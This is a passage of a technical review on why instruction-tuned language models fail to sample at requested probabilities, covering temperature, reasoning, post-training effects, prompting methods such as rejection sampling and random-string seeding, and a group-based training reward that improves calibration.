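### Why temperature cannot repair them

Changing the temperature cannot change which of two answers is more likely, so it cannot correct the small Qwen model, which gave a probability of 67.8 percent when asked for 0.5 percent. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability to 59 percent, and higher temperatures would bring it closer to 50 percent but never below. It would still be at least 49.5 percentage points too high.

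When the model favours the right answer, some temperature will correct its error on any one request, but another request may need a very different temperature. Suppose a model that replies with a single digit gives "1" in 3 percent of calls when asked for 30 percent, and in 2 percent when asked for 45. Correcting the first error takes a temperature of 4.1, and correcting the second takes 19.4. At 4.1, the request for 45 percent would produce "1" only 28 percent of the time. At 19.4, the request for 30 percent would produce it 46 percent of the time. A single temperature could correct every request only if the model followed the log-odds formula and had no label preference.

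*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured score gaps in GPT-4o that vary at least as much. The table compares the measured gap between the two highest-scoring answers with the gap needed to match the request. Dividing the measured gap by the needed gap gives the temperature that would correct that pair.

| Requested probabilities, percent | Gap needed | Gap measured | Temperature needed |
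|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 0.85 | 14.75 | 17 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 7 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 0.29 | above 16 | above 55 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0 | 9.21 | none is high enough |

OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures up to 2. A higher limit would create another problem, because raising the temperature makes all low-scoring tokens more likely, including those that are not valid answers. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every invalid token scores 20 below the best answer. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking any invalid token is about 2 in 10,000. At 4.1, the invalid tokens together are about 760 times as likely as the best answer, so the reply would almost always be nonsense.

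A decoder can prevent invalid replies by allowing only valid answers. When Arabi and colleagues applied this restriction to 100 targets from five families of distributions, the median excess TV was 0.600, compared with 0.589 without it. Invalid replies were therefore not the main source of the error.

Choosing the best temperature separately for each target lowered the median excess TV by 19 percent, to 0.478. This choice required knowledge of the correct answer that a real user would not have, and no single fixed temperature from the same range could do better. On two tasks closer to real use, drawing balls from an urn and answering opinion questions at stated percentages, the median excess TV was still 0.25 at the best of four temperatures between 0.7 and 1.5.

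Gu and colleagues ran the widest set of decoding tests, trying seven temperatures from 0 to 2, eight top-p settings from 0.1 to 1, and several limits on how many of the most likely tokens the decoder may choose from (top-k). For uniform targets, the p-value stayed close to zero at every setting. The digits that Qwen3 8B produced most often were much the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 2, although the frequencies were somewhat more even at 2.

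These tests changed one setting at a time and left the others at the recommended values, which for Qwen3 are a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. The high-temperature tests therefore still used truncation, which removes unlikely tokens and so reduces the variety that a high temperature adds. A high temperature without truncation might have produced smaller errors, but it would also have produced more unusable text.

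### What reasoning changes

When a model reasons first, most of the randomness has to come from the reasoning. Xiao and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning brings the frequency of heads closer to the requested probability. They added a sentence to their coin prompt asking for an analysis of a given length, from 0 to 500 words. For Llama 3.1 70B, longer reasoning reduced the error only slightly, and answering with no reasoning was often worse than letting the model choose its own length. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 72B showed no consistent improvement, and in some cases their error grew as the reasoning got longer.

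Gu and colleagues instead switched reasoning off in models designed to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured certain digits, and Qwen3 8B kept answering 42. The comparison has two weaknesses. The prompt also changed, telling the models to output the value directly, and Qwen3 8B did not fully comply. In one published reply with reasoning mode off, it still explained uniform distributions and described simulating a random integer before giving 42.

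In Foster's comparison, which kept the prompt the same, reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error. Together, these results don't support a general rule that reasoning helps or hurts. The effect may depend on how a model behaves without reasoning and on what it does when it reasons.

One experiment shows how sensible reasoning can still fail. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a prompt told GPT-4o to use a standard sampling method, which is to pick a number u between 0 and 1 and compare it with the cumulative probabilities. For 70 percent A and 30 percent B, the answer is A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. This method produces the requested probabilities exactly if u is uniformly distributed.

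GPT-4o's values of u had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and none of the 200 was above 0.65. It applied the rule correctly every time, so it always answered A. Reasoning had moved the error to an earlier step, where GPT-4o had to come up with a random number and chose one near the middle. If it used similar numbers for a 30 percent coin and answered "1" whenever u was below 0.3, it would answer "1" at most 12 percent of the time for any distribution with this mean and standard deviation, and probably much less.

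In two of the five tasks, GPT-4o usually didn't follow the rule, so a perfectly random u would not have been enough. Its answer matched its own u in 37.5 percent of replies when the five possible answers were equally likely, and in 20 percent when they were not.

When Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, the larger Qwen3 models converted it into digits and bell-curve values that passed the statistical tests. Those models can do the calculation but lack a random number to start from.

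However, the reasoning may not always determine the answer. In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning ended with a 1, but the model answered 4. The published text only summarizes the reasoning, so the 4 may have appeared in a part that the summary left out.

### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, may concentrate the probabilities. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version tests this, because both have the same architecture and original training.

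Gu and colleagues made such a comparison for Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With reasoning switched off, they asked each model for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability and read the probability it gave each digit as the first token. The total variation (TV) distances below are calculated from those published probabilities, so they contain no sampling noise.

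| Model | Probability of the likeliest digit, percent | TV from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 13.5 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 66.2 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 13.6 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 69.4 | 0.65 |

Both base models spread their probability over all ten digits. After post-training, Qwen3 8B put 97 percent of it on two digits, and OLMo put 69 percent on the digit 3. The difference is too large to dismiss, but because the target was uniform, a base model that ignored the request and was unsure which digit came next would also produce a nearly even spread. The base models that Gupta and colleagues tested with coins barely responded to the stated percentage.

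Unequal targets are more informative, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* includes three among its five targets. It compares base and post-trained versions of three models, with 200 calls per target. The table gives the average TV over the five targets and the TV for a choice between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent.

| Model | Five targets, base | Five targets, post-trained | 70/30, base | 70/30, post-trained |
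|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

On average, every post-trained model was further from the target than its base version, and a second run with a different random seed produced the same ranking. The base models were not reliable either. All three missed both of the unequal five-way targets by at least 0.30, while a perfect sampler would miss by about 0.05 with 200 calls.

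Llama is an exception when asked for a 70/30 split, the target closest to a 30 percent coin. After post-training, its error fell from 15 points to 2, which is no more than chance would produce. Post-training probably didn't teach it to sample, because the same model gave one of the two answers about 91 percent of the time when asked for an even split. A preference for one answer may have happened to match the 70 percent request.

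The base and post-trained models got different prompts. Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so the researchers first showed them three example questions with answers. The post-trained models received only the instruction, in their usual chat format. Part of the difference in their results could come from the examples or the format.

A further experiment removes this difference. It starts from the base model's parameters and adds a fraction of the change that post-training made to them. A fraction of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and 1.25 adds 25% more change than post-training made. Every version received the same prompt with three examples. For Qwen2.5, the average TV rose steadily from 0.20 at 0 to 0.46 at 1 and 0.52 at 1.25, while the probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range. For OLMo 2, an earlier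 model in the same family as OLMo 3, the experiment scaled only the change from the first post-training stage, and the TV rose from 0.24 to 0.32 to 0.41.

Qwen2.5's error rose by 0.34 when each version was prompted in its own format, and by 0.26 when the prompts were identical. The change in the parameters therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 0.34 increase, and the difference in prompts perhaps accounts for the rest.

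The damage comes from training the model to follow instructions, not from additional training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained to predict trillions more tokens of text, much of it code. Its average TV was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20.

The models in these pairs all have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the large commercial models, whose base versions are not available. The results also conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that instruction-trained models followed a stated coin percentage slightly better than their base versions. The tasks differed, since Gupta and colleagues had models complete a sentence about a coin, while the models here were asked for a draw. The evidence that post-training makes sampling worse is therefore less consistent for a biased coin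 than for uniform digits.

### Does rewarding correct answers cause the step?

One popular explanation is that the error comes from the rewards used in post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* argues that when training scores each answer separately, repeating the best answer gets the highest reward, so training favors models that do this. The paper gives this explanation as a reason to change the training objective but doesn't test the explanation.

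The logic is easy to check. Suppose a model answers "1" with probability r, and training gives a reward of R₁ for "1" and R₀ for "0". The average reward is

r · R₁ + (1 − r) · R₀.

This is a straight line in r, so its highest point is at r = 0 or r = 1 unless the two rewards are equal. In the gene-read task, a reward for each correct assignment would therefore favour never answering A, the less likely gene. If the correct share of A varied from 0 to 100 percent, the best policy would switch from never answering A to always answering A at 50 percent.

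But when a prompt explicitly asks for a random draw, such as a flip of a 30 percent coin, both "0" and "1" are valid replies, so a grader that looks at one reply at a time would reward them equally. The average reward is then the same for every r, and training would push the model neither toward 30 percent nor toward a step. The explanation must therefore also assume that models learn to commit to one answer on questions with a correct answer and then do the same when someone asks for a coin flip. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

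The stages of OLMo 2's post-training give some evidence against rewards as the main cause. The average TV rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example replies, which uses no rewards. It then rose to 0.411 after training on pairs of replies, which teaches the model to favour the better reply in each pair. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, raised it only to 0.442, so about 85 percent of the increase came before any reward for correct answers. Mistral 7B also got worse after post-training, although its developers describe only training on example replies.

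These figures suggest that rewards for correct answers are probably not necessary for the error, though they may still contribute to it. Each training stage started from the result of the previous one, so the last stage may have had less room to increase the error. Training on example replies could also teach a model to commit to one answer, since most prompts in such training come with a single reply.

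Post-training doesn't always produce a step either. In the same paper's tests of larger models at 70 and 30 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all 200 calls, but GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in only 77 percent of calls. Foster found irregular curves in two post-trained models when they answered without reasoning.

These comparisons also do not isolate the step response, because TV rises whenever a model concentrates on one answer, whether or not the prompt gave that answer the higher probability. Qwen3 8B's concentration on two digits cannot be a step response, since all ten digits had the same requested probability. To show that post-training creates the step, researchers would have to plot full response curves for a base model and for each later stage. To show that rewards create it, they would have to train one base model twice on the same prompts, once with a reward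 for each correct answer and once without, and compare the curves.

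## Which prompting methods bring the frequencies closer?

Users can change a commercial model's prompt even though they cannot retrain the model. Rewording the request helps some models and hurts others. Asking for many draws in one response corrects the totals but does not make the draws random. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen3 models could carry out a sampling calculation but had no random number to start it with, and the methods in this section address that problem.

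Each method gets its randomness from a different source, and that source determines whether the model itself is sampling. One can check this by imagining a temperature of 0, where the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

| Method | Source of randomness | What the model does | 30 percent coin at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized rejection sampling | a program's fair coin and the model's own decisions | accepts or rejects each flip | gives "1" either 0 or 50 percent of the time |
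| String Seed of Thought | the decoder's draws while the model writes a string | computes an answer from the string | always gives the same answer |
| Supplied random number | an outside program | compares the number with 0.3 | still works |
| Simulated generator | a new seed from an outside program for each call | runs the generator's steps by hand | still works |
| Running code | the computer's random number generator | writes the program | still works |

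### Filtering a fair coin

Rejection sampling is a standard statistical method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. Xiao and colleagues wrote it out as a prompt and called the result verbalized rejection sampling. For a 30 percent coin, it has four steps:

1. An ordinary program proposes "0" or "1" with equal probability.
2. The program sends the model a prompt that states the requested probability of "1" (30 percent), the probability with which the program proposes "1" (50 percent), and the proposed value.
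3. The model writes an explanation and then answers T to accept the value or F to reject it.
4. The program keeps an accepted value. After a rejection, it makes a new proposal.

The model should accept every proposed "0" and 42.9 percent of the proposed "1"s. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 500 are zeros and 500 are ones, so the model keeps all the zeros and about 214 of the ones. That leaves 714 values, of which 30 percent are ones. The model accepts about 71 percent of proposals, so each draw takes 1.4 calls on average.

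In general, the model should accept a value x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x)),

where P(x) is the requested probability of x and Q(x) is the probability that the program proposes it. M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), which ensures that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so A(1) = 0.3/(1.4 · 0.5) = 0.429 and A(0) = 1.

The method can help even though accepting a value 42.9 percent of the time is itself a biased coin flip, because an error in the acceptance rate causes a smaller error in the final frequency. Suppose the model proposes 500 ones and 500 zeros, keeps every zero, and accepts 52.9 percent of the ones, which is 10 points too high. That leaves 264 ones and 500 zeros, so ones make up 34.6 percent of the result, 4.6 points above the 30 percent target.

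Xiao and colleagues derive a bound on the final error. If the model accepts one value every time, as it should, and its acceptance rate for the other value is off by at most c, the total variation distance from the request is at most

Q · M · c / (1 − Q · M · c),

where Q is the probability that the program proposes the value the model sometimes rejects. For the 30 percent coin, Q · M is 0.7, so a 10-point error in acceptance can cause an error of at most 7.5 points.

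They then compare this bound with direct sampling, assuming that a direct draw can also be off by up to c. The bound is lower than c only if c < 1/(Q · M) − 1. That allows acceptance errors of up to 43 percentage points for a 30 percent coin, 11 points for a 10 percent coin, and 1 point for a 1 percent coin. They conclude that direct sampling is better for larger errors.

This conclusion is too pessimistic, because it compares worst-case limits, and the limit for rejection sampling is loose. When the program proposes a fair coin and the requested probability of "1" is 50 percent or less, the error in the final frequency is e / ((1 + A)(1 + A + e)), where A is the correct acceptance rate for "1" and e is the error in that rate. This is always smaller than e. With a 10 percent coin and an acceptance rate 20 points too high, the final error is 13.7 points. Direct sampling would be better only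 if the model made much smaller errors when drawing values than when accepting them, or if it also rejected values it should always keep.

The advantage nearly disappears for rare answers. When the target is 1 percent ones, an acceptance rate 10 points too high produces 9.9 percent ones, so almost all of the error remains.

### Is it the prompt or the algorithm?

Xiao and colleagues ran the method until they had 100 accepted values for each of the 101 requests. Averaged over their four wordings, Llama 3.1 70B's STVD fell from 19.8 to 6.1, where a perfect sampler would score about 3. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 20.3 to 5.5, DeepSeek-V3 from 20.3 to 6.7, and GPT-4.1-nano from 21.0 to 11.0. The wording also mattered less, with Llama's scores ranging from 5.4 to 7.6 across the four wordings, compared with 12.5 to 25.4 before.

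To test whether the new prompt caused the improvement by making the models reason differently, the team removed the outside coin and always proposed "1", so that the model's choice to accept or reject served as the biased coin flip. They adjusted the probability stated in the prompt so that the correct acceptance rate equaled the requested probability. For a 30 percent coin, the prompt would state 23.1 percent, because the correct acceptance rate is then 0.231/0.769, or 0.3.

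Another variation included an explanation of how to calculate M, because Llama often left M out and computed only P(x)/Q(x). For a proposed "1" and a 30 percent request, that mistake gives an acceptance rate of 60 percent instead of 43 percent. The table shows Llama's mean STVD for all four combinations.

| Prompt | Always proposes "1" | Fair coin proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 6.1 |
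| With instructions for M | 18.5 | 7.4 |

The new prompt alone lowered Llama's score from 19.8 to 11.9, and the full algorithm lowered it to 6.1. The error formula accounts for most of the second drop, since it would cut the score by about 40 percent, to roughly 7, if the acceptance errors were about equally large for all requests. The evidence for the algorithm is stronger with GPT-4.1-nano. Its score rose to 26.7 with the new prompt alone but fell to 11.0 with the full algorithm, so the prompt cannot explain the improvement.

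The instructions for M made Llama's calculations correct but its sampling worse, and one published reply suggests why. The requested probability of "1" was 75 percent, and Llama had to either keep or reject a "0". It correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third, wrote that it had no random number to compare with this, and rejected the "0" because one third is less than a half. It then wrote that this was an incorrect application of rejection sampling.

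A model that always followed that rule would have a step response in its acceptance decisions. It would reject every "1" for requests below one third and accept everything for requests between one third and two thirds. The STVD would be about 14, better than the 25 of a plain step, but a 30 percent coin would never give "1" and a 40 percent coin would give it half the time. Xiao and colleagues didn't test a model known to have a step response, so their results may not carry over to the models that Yang and Zhang or Foster tested.

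Rejection sampling also gave smaller gains on a harder target. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama on sampling the number of ones in n flips, at 11 requested probabilities. Rejection sampling cut the summed error by 61 percent with one flip but by only 33 percent with five, leaving an average total variation distance of about 0.25.

The outside coin supplies much of the randomness in this method. At a request of 50 percent it supplies all of it, because the model should accept every proposal. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the program could also propose "1" for exactly half of the calls and "0" for the rest. This would keep the frequencies right, but at 50 percent anyone who knew the order of the proposals would know every answer. The program could also have simulated the 30 percent coin itself, using an average of two fair flips for each result.

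### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, prompt the model to write a complex, random-looking string, reason about the question using all of that string, and then answer. The model works out for itself how to turn the string into a choice, and the method uses no outside randomness.

Suppose the string is "k7Q2" and the model is asked for heads 30 percent of the time. Computers store each character as a number, and these four have the codes 107, 55, 81 and 50, which add to 293. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If the remainders 0, 1 and 2 mean heads and the other seven mean tails, the answer is tails. If the last character had been "1", with code 49, the remainder would have been 2 and the answer heads.

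The only randomness comes from the decoder's draws while the model writes the string, and the rest is arithmetic, so here the model and its decoder sample without outside help.

A string works better than the single number GPT-4o had to invent, because it combines many choices whose biases largely cancel. Suppose each character independently has a 60 percent chance of having an odd code. The sum of two such codes is odd 48 percent of the time, and the sum of three is odd 50.4 percent of the time. Each extra character cuts the gap from 50 percent to a fifth of its previous size.

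Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for sums. They assume that the characters are independent and look at the remainder of each code after division by M. If dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the remainder for character i and an even spread over all M values, then the remainder of the sum is within

(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

of an even spread. The bound shrinks as the string grows, provided that most of the distances are below one half. For example, with M = 10 and a distance of 0.3 for each character, a ten-character string gives a remainder within 0.9 percentage points of even. The resulting 30 percent coin can then be off by no more than 0.9 points. This simple form holds when M is a prime number, and the paper's more general version implies it for M = 10 as well.

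Characters in a model's output are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it. A second theorem allows for this, but it has two other conditions. Every character must keep at least some minimum probability whatever came before it, and the formula that turns the string into a number must be chosen at random from a 2-universal family of hash functions. The distance from an even spread then again shrinks exponentially with the length of the string.

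Real models meet these conditions only roughly. Misaki and Akiba checked 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, averaging 45 characters. The remainders of neighbouring codes were close to independent, but some characters became quite unlikely after others. Truncation would break the minimum-probability condition by removing unlikely characters. The second theorem also doesn't cover a model that always uses the same formula. Both theorems assume the arithmetic is correct.

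Arithmetic errors probably limit how long a useful string can be. Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 to choose among nine answers, one with a probability of 36 percent and the others with 8 percent each, using strings of a set length. The total variation distance from the requested probabilities was 0.45 with 8 characters and 0.14 with about 24, close to the 0.13 of an ordinary random number generator. It rose to 0.26 when they asked for 128 characters, which they attribute to arithmetic errors in the longer calculations.

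### Results by model

The team tested a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads, among other tasks. They made ten sets of 100 independent calls for each model, both with the string prompt and with a baseline prompt that asked for reasoning but no string. The table shows the average miss in percentage points and, for the nine-way choice, the total variation distance, also in points.

| Model | Coin, no string | Coin, string | Nine-way, no string | Nine-way, string |
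|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| Random number generator | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Without the string, all five models almost never answered heads, as in a step response. With it, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to 30 percent as the random number generator did. They could still have a small bias. A model with a true rate of 32 percent would miss the target by an average of about 4.1 points in sets of 100 calls, compared with 3.7 for a perfect sampler, and ten sets are too few to detect that difference.

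GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini improved but still missed by more than 10 percentage points. Both probably still gave heads, the rarer answer, too seldom. The paper also reports the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a 30 percent coin is larger when a model gives too few heads than when it gives too many by the same amount. The published values fit about 19 percent heads for GPT-4o and 17 percent for o4-mini.

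A shorter prompt worked about as well on the coin. It only told DeepSeek-R1 to write a complex string, manipulate it to guide any random decision, and then answer. However, Misaki and Akiba warn that the model must write out the calculation, because reasoning models may otherwise make up a derivation without using the string.

The team also compared the method with other prompting approaches on DeepSeek-R1, using targets with 2 to 64 possible answers. The best alternative chose among 50 paraphrases of the prompt and shuffled the order of the answers, so its randomness came from the program that varied the prompt. This worked well when the target probabilities were equal and less well when they were unequal, probably because shuffling removes the effect of the model's preference for certain positions but doesn't make it follow the stated numbers.

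In rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek-R1 with a string averaged a score near zero over 100-game matches against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. It scored lower when the prompt only told it to vary its moves. The model couldn't see earlier games, so its moves had no pattern over time, and the programs could gain only from moves it played too often. The near-zero score is therefore mainly further evidence that it played the three moves nearly equally often.

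### Where the string method fails

The method depends on the model using the whole string. For a fair coin, QwQ-32B missed the target frequency by an average of 6.6 points with the string and 5.0 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its replies and found that 947 strings began with the digit 7. In 50 replies, the model based its answer on the first character alone. Of these, 45 had strings beginning with 7, and 43 of those 45 gave tails. At that rate, the shortcut would shift the overall frequency by only about 2 points, but a model that used it every time would nearly always answer tails.

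Small models often can't carry out the calculation. Qwen3 1.7B did worse on a fair coin with the string, as its published scores correspond to giving one side about 90 percent of the time, up from about 70 percent without it. Qwen3 8B improved on the 30 percent coin but still missed by nearly 20 points. Size isn't the only factor, though, since a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 specialised for reasoning went from always answering tails to nearly matching the random number generator.

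The gains are also small for continuous distributions. For DeepSeek-R1, the largest gap between the observed and requested share of values below any given point fell from 0.22 to 0.19 for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and from 0.13 to 0.11 for the normal distribution. With the 100 draws used in each set, a perfect sampler would average about 0.09. Any unevenness in how the model turns its string into a value shows up in a decimal between 0 and 1, whereas choosing heads or tails takes only a rough random number.

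Misaki and Akiba argue that long reasoning can supply randomness even without random decoding. They had a model write 100 strings one after another at a temperature of 0, with its earlier strings in the prompt, and found that the strings were harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer. But strings that look complex can still be fully predictable, and repeating the whole experiment at a temperature of 0 should produce the same 100 strings.

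### Starting from a supplied number

Gu and colleagues put a different random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to use it. For a 30 percent coin, this means comparing the number with 0.3. In one example, Qwen3 32B received 0.639 and had to pick one of seven colours with equal probability. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple.

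Whether a model can do this depends on its size. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed the statistical test, while the 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B models passed. Those four all had a p-value of 0.23, probably because they received the same random numbers and converted nearly all of them correctly. When asked for values from a normal distribution, the 4B model failed with a p-value of about 10^-46, while the three larger models passed.

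Models also seem able to match unequal probabilities, like those of the 30 percent coin. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B for one of four directions with probabilities of 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent. Their chart shows frequencies close to these targets, but they don't give a test result for this case.

The outside program does all the sampling in this method. The model applies a fixed rule, and its own randomness can only introduce mistakes.

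Some random inputs are easier for a model to use than others. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 a new random string with each call, instead of letting it write its own. This also reduced the errors, but for unequal probabilities the model did better with its own strings. They suspect that it writes strings of a length and type it can handle more easily. A decimal number between 0 and 1 avoids most of that difficulty, because for a coin the model only has to compare the number with the requested probability.

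### Simulating a random number generator by hand

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into values that look random. A toy version multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The remainder is then divided by 16, and a 30 percent coin returns "1" if the result is below 0.3. The seed 3 gives 18, then 2, then 0.125, so the coin returns "1". The seed 7 gives 38, then 6, then 0.375, so the coin returns "0". Real generators use much larger numbers.

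Gu and colleagues gave models the code of such a generator and a new seed for each call, and asked them to work out the result without running the code. For digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3 8B got the generator's exact answer 97.5 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 percent, and Qwen3 1.7B 21.3 percent. At 94.3 percent accuracy, the distance between the model's frequencies and the generator's is at most 5.7 points, and less if some of the wrong answers cancel out.

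The models had trouble with the normal distribution. Each value required two uniform numbers from the generator, combined using a formula called the Box-Muller transform. The generator's internal state had become very large by the second number, and the models made mistakes when multiplying it.

The seeds again come from outside the model. In these tests, a seed could be just the call number plus a constant, which is enough for realistic frequencies, but someone who knew the seeds and the code could calculate every answer in advance. When Gu and colleagues asked the models to choose their own seeds, the models chose some more often than others, and the frequencies were wrong again. The method is also slow because each draw takes a long written calculation.

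### Running code

If a model can run code, it is much easier to have it call the computer's random number generator, which takes one line of code for a 30 percent coin. Xiao and colleagues agree that this is the efficient way to get unbiased draws when it is available, and they intend their method for settings where it isn't.

Even running code can fail to produce random samples. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the models wrote sensible programs that did not set a seed. The results were still nearly the same on each run, probably because the system that ran the code started every session with the same seed. Telling the models to set a new seed, for example from the current time, fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that sets the seed, and calls made at almost the same moment could still give biased results. The team suggests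 a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that the model never has to handle seeds.

The model must also use its tools reliably. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 two random-number tools for open-ended questions, it often got the function names or arguments wrong.

When the tool works, the frequencies measure the quality of the computer's random number generator and the model's ability to call it. They don't show whether the model could produce heads 30 percent of the time from its own token probabilities.

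## Can a model be trained to sample at the stated probability?

Training can bring a model's frequencies much closer to the stated probabilities, even for distributions not in the training data. The evidence comes from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Unlike the prompting methods, training changes the model's answer probabilities, so a one-word reply can serve as the draw.

### Why ordinary rewards fit badly

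Scoring each answer on its own can't teach a model to answer heads 30 percent of the time because, as shown earlier, no fixed pair of rewards for heads and tails makes 30 percent better than every other frequency.

The trainer therefore has to look at many answers together. A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) already collects them. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the trainer gives each answer a reward and subtracts the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

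A model learns nothing if every answer in a group is rewarded by the whole group's distance from the request, because training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose a group of 11 flips contains 6 heads when the request is 30 percent. Its TV is 0.245, so every answer gets a reward of −0.245. The group's average is also −0.245, so subtracting it leaves zero for every answer. Arabi and colleagues tried this for ten training steps, and the update was zero each time.

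They then split 256 answers to one prompt into four subgroups of 64 and compared the subgroups' scores. This gives only a weak signal, because heads and tails in the same subgroup still get the same reward. After 600 steps, the median TV on most of the training targets was 0.55, the same as at the start.

The subgroup score is also biased against rare answers, because even a perfect sampler misses the target by chance in 64 draws. Suppose one answer should appear 90 percent of the time and 64 others should share the remaining 10 percent. A model that always gives the common answer has a TV of 0.100, which is better than the 0.106 that a perfect sampler averages.

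### Rewarding answers that are too rare

The solution in *Sample What You Say* is to give each answer its own reward, based on the rest of the group:

reward = 2 · (target probability of the answer − its share among the other answers).

In the group with 6 heads and 5 tails, 5 of the 10 answers other than a given head are also heads, so each head's reward is 2 · (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4. For each tail, 4 of the other 10 answers are tails, so its reward is 2 · (0.7 − 0.4) = +0.6. Subtracting the group's average of about 0.05 leaves −0.45 for heads and +0.55 for tails, so training makes heads less likely.

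Suppose the model gives heads with probability r and the request is p. The average reward is then 2(p − r) for heads and 2(r − p) for tails. The average for heads is negative when heads are too common and positive when they are too rare. Both averages are zero when r = p, a balance point that a fixed reward for heads doesn't have.

Arabi and colleagues call this reward the witness advantage, after a function that statisticians use to compare two distributions. They prove that, before the group average is subtracted, the expected update is a gradient descent step on the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the requested ones. For a coin, that sum is 2(r − p)². The proof requires leaving each answer out of its own count. Including it would push the model to concentrate on fewer answers.

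Subtracting the group average restores a little of that push. With groups of 64, it shifts the probability that training would ideally reach by at most 1.6 percentage points. By the paper's formula, a model asked for heads 30 percent of the time would produce it 29.7 percent of the time, an error too small to matter for most uses.

On some targets, the size of the reward matters as well as its sign. A version that gave only +1 to answers that were too rare and −1 to answers that were too common worked about as well as the full reward on most targets, including coins. But on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes, its median TV ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64 answers, one with a target of 0.1 percent usually doesn't appear among the other 63, so it looks too rare and gets +1 even when the model already gives it several times too often.

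A reward for variety alone worsened the median excess TV on most training targets from 0.477 to 0.663, because many targets have less spread than the untrained model's output.

### How much a small model improved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets, 16 each from the biased coin, binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf families. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. The table compares the result with that of supervised training on the target probabilities, a method the next part explains. The first two rows leave out Zipf targets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

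| Measure | Untrained | Witness advantage | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess TV, training targets | 0.477 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Excess TV, same families with new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
| Excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| MMLU, percent correct | 58.4 | 58.3 | 48.2 |
| IFEval, percent correct | 51.2 | 52.8 | 28.1 |

The witness advantage removed 79 percent of the excess TV on the training targets, 67 percent on new parameters and 36 percent on new families, while general ability hardly changed. On the 16 training coins, the median excess TV fell from 0.361 to 0.034, so a typical coin's heads rate was about 3 percentage points further from its target than chance would explain.

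After training, the model still gave very rare answers too often. When the requested probability of heads was 0.5 percent, training lowered the actual probability from 67.8 to 4.1 percent, still about eight times the target. The bias from subtracting the group average can't be the cause, because it would push such a rare answer below its target.

A more likely cause is that squared error only weakly corrects small misses. If training adjusted the log-odds of heads directly, the expected push would be 4r(1 − r)(p − r). At 4.1 percent, this push is about a hundred times weaker than at 67.8 percent.

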